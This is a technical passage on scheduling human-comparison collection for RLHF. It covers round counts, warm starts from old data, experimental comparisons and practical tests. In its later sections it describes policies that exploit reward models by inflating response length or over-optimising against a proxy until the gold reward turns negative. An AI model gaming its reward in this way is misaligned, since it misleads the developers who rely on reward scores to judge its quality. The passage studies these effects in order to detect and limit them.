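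GSHF needs d log d rounds because its opponent tends to push each round in a single direction, and its analysis counts the round as one comparison. The round count reflects this algorithm and its proof more than the difficulty of the problem. If the features are known and the developer can write responses in every direction, spreading m comparisons evenly by a G-optimal design makes every width at most √(d/m). With β of about √d / κ, the gap of the fitted policy is then at most about d / (κ√m). This bound reaches 0.1 after 259,000 comparisons, all in one round.

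Both assumptions fail for language models. The features change when the developer retrains the reward model, and a model cannot produce a good response on demand if it has never learned to write one. Collecting data in rounds is useful because the policy after the first round writes responses that the reference policy rarely wrote.

Rounds also save comparisons when a problem is easier than the worst case. *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration* (2025) studies learners that receive numerical rewards and only have to identify the right options, and derives a lower bound on the rounds needed for a given sample efficiency. It adapts a result from collaborative learning to show that some two-option problems need at least order log(1/Δ) / log log(1/Δ) rounds, where Δ is the gap between the options. The expression equals about three for a gap of 0.01 and four for 0.0001, so even high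 sample efficiency requires few rounds when there are few options.

### Two rounds under a KL penalty

The KL penalty permits a much shorter schedule. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, prove that two rounds are enough if the reference policy already covers the possible responses well. (They write the penalty as 1/η, so the formulas below invert their η.) Their algorithm has five steps:

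1. Draw m₁ prompts, sample both responses from the reference policy, and collect comparisons.
2. Fit the reward by maximum likelihood and compute its Gibbs policy, the intermediate policy.
3. Draw m₂ new prompts, sample both responses from the intermediate policy, and collect comparisons.
4. Refit the reward on the comparisons from both rounds.
5. Return the Gibbs policy for the new reward.

The second round works because the intermediate policy is already close to the best one. Suppose the first round leaves an error of at most ρ in the reward of every response. The ratio between the two policies is

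π_opt(a | x) / π̂(a | x) = exp((r − r̂)/η) · Ẑ(x)/Z(x),

where π̂ is the Gibbs policy for the fitted reward r̂, and Ẑ and Z are the two scaling factors. The exponential is at most exp(ρ/η). Each term in Ẑ is at most exp(ρ/η) times the matching term in Z, so the second factor has the same limit. Together they give

π_opt(a | x) / π̂(a | x) ≤ exp(2ρ/η).

With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, the best policy can be at most exp(2), or 7.4, times as likely as the intermediate policy to give any response. The limit relative to the reference policy is 22,026 times. In the three-response example, the best policy is 8.6 times as likely as the reference policy to give C. If the first round's estimates were 0.1 too low for C and 0.1 too high for A and B, the intermediate policy would still give C 45% of the time, and the best policy would be only 1.9 times as likely to give it.

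The first round therefore needs only enough comparisons to reduce ρ to about η. Zhao, Ye and colleagues apply the same condition to the reward after the second round, and together the two conditions keep the ratio in their proof to at most exp(4), or about 55. The second round's comparisons can then be used to make the reward more accurate. As in the offline analysis by Zhao, Ji and colleagues, the gap is at most 1/η times an average squared reward error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/m₂.

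Theorem 4.7 turns this into round sizes:

m₁ of order (D²/η²) · exp(R) · log(𝒩/δ),

m₂ of order (1/(ηε)) · exp(R) · log(𝒩/δ).

R bounds the reward, and 𝒩 is the number of reward functions needed to approximate the class closely. D² measures how well the reference policy covers the responses. It is the largest ratio of the squared reward error on a single response to the average squared error on the reference policy's responses, after removing constant shifts, which comparisons cannot detect. For linear rewards, the best-designed reference policy has D² of order d. The target ε appears only in the second round and D² only in the first, so the two requirements add instead of multiplying.

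The table evaluates these formulas for ten features, η = 0.1, R = 1, D² = 10 and δ = 0.05, which give a logarithmic factor of about 117. All the figures omit constants, and the GSHF figures also omit logarithmic factors, which favours GSHF.

| Target gap ε | First round | Second round | GSHF, 36 rounds in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 317,000 | 32,000 | 931,000 |
| 0.01 | 317,000 | 317,000 | 93 million |
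| 0.001 | 317,000 | 3.2 million | 9.3 billion |

Further rounds could not improve much on the second. Zhao, Ye and colleagues prove that on some problems every algorithm, including a fully online one, needs at least order log 𝒩 / (ηε) comparisons when ε is small. The second round is within a factor of about exp(R) of that limit, so more rounds could mainly reduce the comparisons needed in the first. In the example, the first round is no longer the larger of the two once ε falls below η/D², or 0.01. Zhao, Ye and colleagues say that the hybrid approach of Xiong and colleagues would need a number of rounds proportional to the number of responses when that number is finite. They see the short schedule as better suited to human raters, because collecting labels while the model is changing is expensive.

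### When two rounds are too few

The crucial assumption is that the reference policy has good coverage. In the earlier example, where the reference policy writes the excellent response once in 10,000 samples, D² is at least 2,500, and the first round would need about 680,000 comparisons before the logarithmic factor. Most of them would be between ordinary responses. GSHF with explicit exploration does not require this coverage.

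A light penalty requires even more comparisons. At η = 0.001, the value used for Anthropic's 2022 assistant, the first round has to measure every reward to within about 0.001. Even with D² = 10, that takes about 27 million comparisons, not counting the logarithmic factor. At η = 0.5, the same formula gives about 110.

A planner who wants a light penalty could lower it in stages, training the first policy with η = 0.5, the next with η = 0.1, and so on, and collecting a round of comparisons at each stage. Each policy would then be a moderate distance from the last. Xiong and colleagues use this idea for a different purpose, sampling from the Gibbs policy of a fixed reward. When the best response leads the average by a reward of 1, direct sampling at η = 0.1 accepts only about 0.004% of candidates, while a path of eleven steps accepts more than a third at each step. The two-round theorem does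 not cover staged penalties, so whether they also reduce the number of human comparisons is an open question.

An offline dataset can replace the first round if its responses came from the reference policy or at least cover the same responses. The schedule then needs only one round of new comparisons. The developer can check coverage by testing whether the uncertainty about each reward, β × width, is below η. The two-direction example fails this check because, with β = 4 and η = 0.1, the uncertainty is 0.13 for response 1 and 4 for response 2. Borrowed data such as Meta's StackExchange comparisons may well fail too.

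Another practical weakness of the second round is that both responses come from the same intermediate policy, so they may be nearly identical. In the three-response example at η = 0.1, a well-fitted intermediate policy would produce the same response twice in 75% of pairs. Skipping identical pairs, as Dong and colleagues did, avoids collecting uninformative labels. A developer could also draw one response in some pairs from the reference policy, as Wu and colleagues do in greedy sampling.

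Zhao, Ye and colleagues tested the schedule on synthetic data with five responses, ten-dimensional contexts and a uniform reference policy, repeating each test ten times. When they split the comparisons equally between the two rounds, the gap was much smaller than when every response came from the reference policy. The experiment shows that the second round helps, but it included no schedule with more than two rounds, so it does not test whether two are enough. A uniform policy over five responses also covers all of them, and coverage is the condition most likely to fail for a language model.

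The table lists the round counts, with logarithmic factors and constants omitted unless shown.

| Setting | Rounds or updates | Main assumptions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, explicit exploration | d log d rounds; 36 for d = 10 | Linear reward, Bradley-Terry model; choose the best round by validation | Xiong and colleagues |
| Comparisons, KL penalty | 2 rounds | Reference policy covers all relevant responses; first round large enough for an error of about η | Zhao, Ye and colleagues |
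| Updates at any time, linear rewards | d log N updates | Numerical rewards; update times depend on the data | *Almost Optimal Batch-Regret Tradeoff for Batch Linear Contextual Bandits* |
| Updates at any time, general models | dH log N updates | Numerical rewards; H stages | Xiong, Wang and Yang |
| Equal rounds fixed in advance | √N rounds to match online regret | Numerical linear rewards, one stage | Xiong, Wang and Yang |
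| Prompts from one distribution | log log N rounds | Numerical linear rewards | *Linear Bandits with Limited Adaptivity and Learning Distributional Optimal Design* |
| Prompts chosen by an adversary | At least d log N / log(d log N) updates | Numerical linear rewards, near-optimal regret | *Linear Bandits with Limited Adaptivity and Learning Distributional Optimal Design* |
| H stages, deterministic policies | At least dH rounds | Linear rewards and transitions; polynomial round size | Huang and colleagues |
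| H stages, any policies | At least H / ⌈log_d(mH)⌉ rounds; no limit at H = 1 | Linear rewards and transitions; polynomial round size | Huang and colleagues |
| Two options, identify the better | At least log(1/Δ) / log log(1/Δ) rounds | Numerical rewards, sample-efficient learner | *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration* |

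## Testing whether batching and warm-starting paid off

The round counts above come from proofs, and the accompanying experiments mostly use a few simulated options instead of text. To learn whether collecting labels in rounds and reusing old data help a real language model, a developer needs to compare schedules that use the same number of labels. The fullest recent comparison is the Google DeepMind experiment by Asghari and colleagues, described earlier, which tested offline, periodic and online schedules.

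### Offline, periodic and online updating on one model

Every run started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had learned from example answers but not from comparisons. The simulated rater was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored the two responses to a prompt, turned the difference into a Bradley-Terry probability and drew the winner according to that probability. Training used 200,000 prompts, with one comparison for each. To measure progress, Asghari and colleagues generated one response from the trained model and one from the starting model for each of 1,000 other prompts, then averaged the rater's probability of preferring the trained model's response.

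They also tested a fourth method, information-directed exploration, which follows the online schedule but chooses which pairs of responses the rater compares. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt. The reward model has 100 small extra networks that each predict the probability that one response beats another, and the algorithm sends the rater the pair on which these predictions vary most. One prompt asked whether a remark about water intake was positive or negative. The responses in the pair with the least variance gave the same answer in different words, while those in the pair with the most variance answered "positive" and "neutral".

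With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, information-directed exploration matched the offline method trained on 200,000. The paper gives no comparable figure for the periodic schedule. It plots that schedule's win rates without stating them, and reports only that all three alternatives do much better than offline training.

The periodic schedule is also identical to the offline method for its first 25,600 comparisons, because its first round uses only responses from the starting model. Information-directed exploration reached its tenfold saving before that round ended. A smaller first round might have let the periodic schedule improve sooner, but the experiment did not include one.

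The methods also differ in more than their schedules. In one pass over 64 comparisons, the offline and periodic versions train the policy on 128 ordered pairs of randomly sampled responses. The online versions use 512 pairs, most of them chosen for a large difference in estimated reward, and add a correction against late collapse, described below. Asghari and colleagues developed each method by trial and error, so the amount of tuning may have differed too. The gap in results between eight rounds and 3,100 updates therefore doesn't cleanly measure the benefit of updating more often. The rater is also a limitation, because it follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly and judges the final policies as well.

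The paper's best-known number, a 1,000-fold saving at a million comparisons, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted each win-rate curve with

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b),

where n is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted constants. If two methods follow such curves, the saving grows as a power of n. For it to rise from 10 at 20,000 comparisons to 1,000 at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for information-directed exploration as for offline training. With a ratio of 1.8, the saving at a million would be about 230. The projection also requires offline training to follow its curve up to a billion comparisons, 5,000 times the largest budget in the experiment.

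### A warm start against a larger fixed dataset

Xiong and colleagues tested the warm start directly in an older experiment with a weaker model, Open-LLaMA-3B-V2. They trained the offline methods on a dataset of 77,000 comparisons they had built on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The hybrid method, GSHF with the reference policy as the opponent, started with 25,000 of those comparisons, added 52,000 new ones and ran DPO for three iterations. A reward model, UltraRM-13B, labeled every comparison and also produced the final score, called the gold reward.

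| Method | Comparisons | Gold reward | Gold reward on unfamiliar prompts | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | none | 0.27 | −0.21 | — |
| DPO | 77,000 old | 2.15 | 1.71 | 241 |
| RSO | 77,000 old | 2.25 | 1.89 | 275 |
| Multi-step RSO | 77,000 old | 2.59 | 2.41 | 240 |
| Hybrid GSHF | 25,000 old, 52,000 new | 2.67 | 2.46 | 263 |

Rejection sampling optimization (RSO) trains a reward model on the old comparisons, uses it to select and label new responses, and runs DPO on those. The multi-step version lowers η in stages, as in the eleven-step path described earlier. It achieved about 85% of hybrid GSHF's gain over DPO without collecting any new comparisons. Much of the apparent benefit of new labels was therefore available from better use of the old ones.

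Response length rose from 161 to 243 to 263 over the three iterations, and Xiong and colleagues suspect this explains part of the improvement, since many reward models favour long answers. Length can't explain all of it, because multi-step RSO scored 0.44 higher than DPO with responses of the same length.

The labeller is a more serious confound. UltraRM-13B labelled the training pairs, picked DPO's best checkpoint and judged the results, and its own training data included both sources of test prompts. A policy that learned UltraRM-13B's quirks would score well. Using UltraRM-13B to pick the checkpoint made the DPO baseline stronger, because the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was usually not the best one, but this took judgements that were not counted in the budget of 77,000.

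As a partial check, GPT-4 compared hybrid GSHF with DPO on 100 prompts from the original source. It preferred hybrid GSHF 42 times and DPO 13 times, with 45 ties. The evidence on unfamiliar prompts is unclear because the paper's summary gives hybrid GSHF a score of 0.59 against DPO, while its detailed counts work out to 0.52. Those counts are identical to RSO's, so they may have been copied by mistake.

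The experiment also lacks two controls: a run that collected all 77,000 comparisons in rounds, which would have shown whether the old data helped, and a run that collected the 52,000 new ones in a single round. The old responses came from a model closely related to the starting model, so the experiment didn't test a dataset from elsewhere.

### Studies that hold part of the budget fixed

More recent experiments change one or two of these choices at a time. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, small reward models and a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the simulated rater. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts. They compared training the reward model on the latest round alone, on all the data so far, and on a fixed-size sample from all rounds.

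Pooling all rounds gave the best results, most clearly when the policy had moved 50 to 200 nats from the starting model. Sampling came second, slightly ahead of using the latest round alone. All three strategies used the same number of labels, so this is a fair test of how to use them. The comparison includes the pooling baseline that the HPO simulation lacked, although Wolf and colleagues pooled rounds from one simulated rater rather than an outside dataset.

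Their results also give some evidence that collecting comparisons in rounds helps in itself. A reward model trained only on the fourth round's comparisons led to a much better policy than one trained on the same number of comparisons from the first round. The later comparisons were more useful because they concerned responses from an already improved policy. The developer would still have had to pay for the earlier rounds to get that policy. Improvement levelled off after three rounds.

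*SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) held the number of training pairs fixed and varied the share drawn from UltraFeedback, whose responses came from a range of other models, and from the starting model itself. An even mix did best. For an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 14.2% with UltraFeedback alone, 15.2% with the model's own responses alone and 20.6% with the mix. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 27.9%, 27.3% and 29.4%, a gain of about one standard error.

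The model's own responses helped more on mathematics and coding, by 5.7 and 7.0 points for the Llama model. Old responses helped more on creative writing and personal recommendations, by about three points each. These differences are uncertain, since a category with 100 of the benchmark's 805 prompts would have a standard error of about 4.5 points. The old data seem to have contributed good responses that the model would not have written. Raising the sampling temperature also increased variety, but it produced worse responses and worse results. The experiment used a single round with a reward model as labeller, so it provides evidence about the share of old data but not the number of rounds.

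The value of choosing pairs is also in dispute. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active selection with random pairs, using online DPO on models of up to 7 billion parameters and the same number of labels for each method. Active selection produced little or no gain in win rate, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. The selection rule may explain the difference from the DeepMind result. Oh and colleagues chose the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest estimated difference in reward. Theory predicts a weak result from this rule because such lopsided pairs carry little information. Information-directed exploration instead selects pairs on which predictions disagree.

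Several studies vary how often the response-writing model is refreshed when labels come from software. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) defines s as the number of training steps between refreshes, so s = 1 is fully online. *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026) used less frequent refreshes for protein design, citing a finding by Lanchantin and colleagues that they were as effective as fully online training. Its labels come from programs that predict a protein's properties and can label any number of new designs. This evidence supports less frequent refreshes but leaves open how many human labels a schedule in rounds would need.

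### A test for one project

A developer can test whether batching and warm-starting helped a particular project by measuring their effects separately. Suppose the developer has 20,000 old comparisons and can collect 20,000 new ones. Four runs, or arms, cover every combination of the two methods.

| Arm | Old comparisons | New comparisons | Source of the new responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, one round | none | 20,000 | Starting model |
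| Cold, four rounds | none | 4 × 5,000 | Starting model, then each round's new model |
| Warm, one round | 20,000 | 20,000 | Model fitted to the old data |
| Warm, four rounds | 20,000 | 4 × 5,000 | Model fitted to the old data, then each round's new model |

Comparing four rounds with one, both with and without the old data, measures the effect of using more rounds. Comparing warm starts with cold starts measures the effect of the old data. This design treats the old comparisons as free. If the developer would have to buy them, the cold arms should get 40,000 new comparisons each.

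1. **Use one training method.** All arms need the same loss, the same rule for choosing pairs and the same tuning effort. They should also all have a separate reward model or all do without one. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) found that iterative DPO beat offline DPO, and attributes part of the gap to the preference model that only the iterative version maintained.
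2. **Share the first round.** The two cold arms can use the same first 5,000 comparisons, and so can the two warm arms. This saves 10,000 labels and removes one source of chance differences. *PILAF* (2025), which compares ways of sampling pairs, similarly started the second iteration of every method from the same first-round policy.
3. **Keep the judge out of training.** The final verdicts should come from people, or at least from a model that has labelled no training data, on prompts that no arm has seen. With 2,500 prompts and one human verdict on each, the standard error is about one percentage point, so a three-point lead would be clear.
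4. **Save checkpoints from every round.** The developer should use one set of prompts to choose the best checkpoint and another to report its score, as Asghari and colleagues did. If 20 equally good checkpoints each received 1,000 verdicts, the luckiest would look about three points better than it is.
5. **Plot reward against KL divergence.** A higher reward may only mean that a policy has moved further from the reference. With η = 0.01, a policy with reward 2.0 at 20 nats scores 1.8 on the training objective, while one with reward 2.3 at 60 nats scores 1.7. A schedule is better if its curve is higher at the same divergence, as each iteration of hybrid GSHF was compared with the one before.
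6. **Repeat the training.** Wolf and colleagues ran most of their configurations with eight random seeds. Repeats can reuse the same labels for the first round, but in later rounds different policies write different responses, which need new labels.

Running the four arms with a single seed takes 70,000 new comparisons, 3.5 times the budget the experiment is meant to plan. Few projects could justify collecting that many from human raters. It would be cheaper to run all four arms first with a reward model as the labeller, using several seeds, and then collect human labels only for the two most promising. The simulated runs can rule out a schedule that collapses or a pair-selection rule that adds nothing. They are less reliable for judging the value of old data, because the new human raters might differ from the old ones in ways the reward model does not.

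### Collapse late in training

During online training, the win rate often rises and then falls steeply, which Asghari and colleagues call tanking. A developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint or delay the fall by lowering the learning rate, but Asghari and colleagues got better results from a small change to the training signal than from either.

Their update raises or lowers the log-probability of a response Y, compared with another response Y′, in proportion to

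P̂(Y beats Y′) − 1/2 + ε,

where P̂ is the reward model's estimate. The earlier versions have ε = 0. The new term, a small positive constant, is the affirmative nudge. A separate KL penalty keeps the policy close to a running average of its own recent versions.

Suppose the reward model gives Y a 60% chance of winning and ε = 0.02. The pair enters training in both orders, so Y receives a signal of 0.12 and Y′ receives −0.08. Without the nudge, the signals would be 0.10 and −0.10. Two equally good responses would each receive 0.02 instead of 0.

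Asghari and colleagues don't explain why this prevents the collapse. One plausible reason is that lowering a response's probability moves that probability to other text, and nothing controls which text. After thousands of updates, some of it may end up on nonsense. The nudge shifts the balance towards responses that the model has generated.

A collapse in ordinary DPO fits this explanation. *AIR* (2025) paired high-scoring responses from other models with low-scoring ones from the model in training, so the model's own response always lost. Training kept lowering the probability of the model's own outputs, and alignment collapsed. A developer who pairs old responses with new ones should therefore check how often the current model's response loses.

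A falling win rate on held-out prompts is the clearest sign of collapse, but some judges don't detect collapse. When Oh and colleagues trained against DeBERTa, a weak judge, win rates often passed 90% while accuracy on standard benchmarks dropped by more than 10 points. Averages across seeds can also hide collapse. With a different judge and random pairs, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model lost an average of 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9, because only some seeds collapsed. Active selection largely prevented these collapses, which was its clearest benefit. A schedule test should run a few benchmarks on every checkpoint and report the worst seed as well as the average.

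### Longer answers and exploited reward models

When responses are inflated in length, the raw win rate exceeds the length-controlled one. In the 7-billion-parameter GSHF experiment described earlier, the raw win rate was 30.5% and the length-controlled rate was 24.2%. A developer who looked only at the raw rate would have overestimated the benefit of rounds. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a model after pretraining, subtracts a penalty proportional to length from the reward and tracks the reward on a separate benchmark during training.

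Policies can over-optimise in ways other than lengthening their responses, and a held-out judge can reveal this. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the policy trained after a single round of comparisons had a negative gold reward once it was about 200 nats from the starting model. With the later reward models, the gold reward stayed positive at the same distance. They also compared the full distributions of the two sets of scores, since a policy can exploit errors among the highest-scoring responses that barely affect the average.

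More comparisons of old responses do not necessarily fix this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a reward model too simple to match human preferences everywhere learns the best fit to the responses it was trained on. That fit becomes wrong as the policy moves away from those responses, even with unlimited training data. For example, a model in which quality rises steadily with length may fit short answers well but then reward the policy for writing ever longer ones. New rounds help because they include those longer answers.

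Damage from one round can carry over into the next. Wolf and colleagues found that restarting the policy from the original model in every round was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous round never recovered from early exploitation, and their average gold reward was not above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of earlier and newly trained weights did better than continuing but worse than restarting. Dong and colleagues continued from the previous model without reported harm, so the risk probably depends on how hard each round optimises.

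### Rounds and old data that add nothing

A round may pass every quality check and still add no information. *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (2025) trained a speech model in rounds of 200 human comparisons. The model's Elo score, based on listeners' preferences, started at 1,150 and peaked at 1,190 in the second round, a gain equivalent to winning about 56% of comparisons with the starting model. The paper suggests that later pairs were less informative because the policy was changing less from round to round. Each round also used no comparisons from earlier rounds, so the model may also have forgotten some of what it had learned.

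A single round without improvement is a poor reason to stop collecting data. *FLOORA* (2026) retrained its architectural design model on increasing amounts of human feedback, from 1,500 to 9,000 examples. The gains generally shrank, but two of the largest came at 3,000 examples and at 9,000, the last step. Performance on its synthetic test set levelled off earlier. The paper warns that the later examples also came from better models, so the curve cannot separate the effect of the amount of feedback from the effect of when it was collected.

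A more direct check uses the new answers before they enter training. The developer sets aside half of the round's answers, refits the reward model on the other half, and compares how well the old and new reward models predict the half set aside. If they predict equally well, the reward model has learned little from the round about the current policy's responses. The next round needs different prompts or a different opponent, or the budget is better spent elsewhere.

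Old data can also make the policy worse. *StalePO* (2026) describes this problem in machine translation, where companies keep human corrections of an earlier system's output. The corrected translations are typically worse than the current model's on most aspects of quality and better on a few, so a method that imitates them loses more than it gains. To check for this, the developer can have raters compare the old preferred responses with the current model's on a few hundred prompts. With 400 verdicts, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to show whether raters still prefer the old responses.
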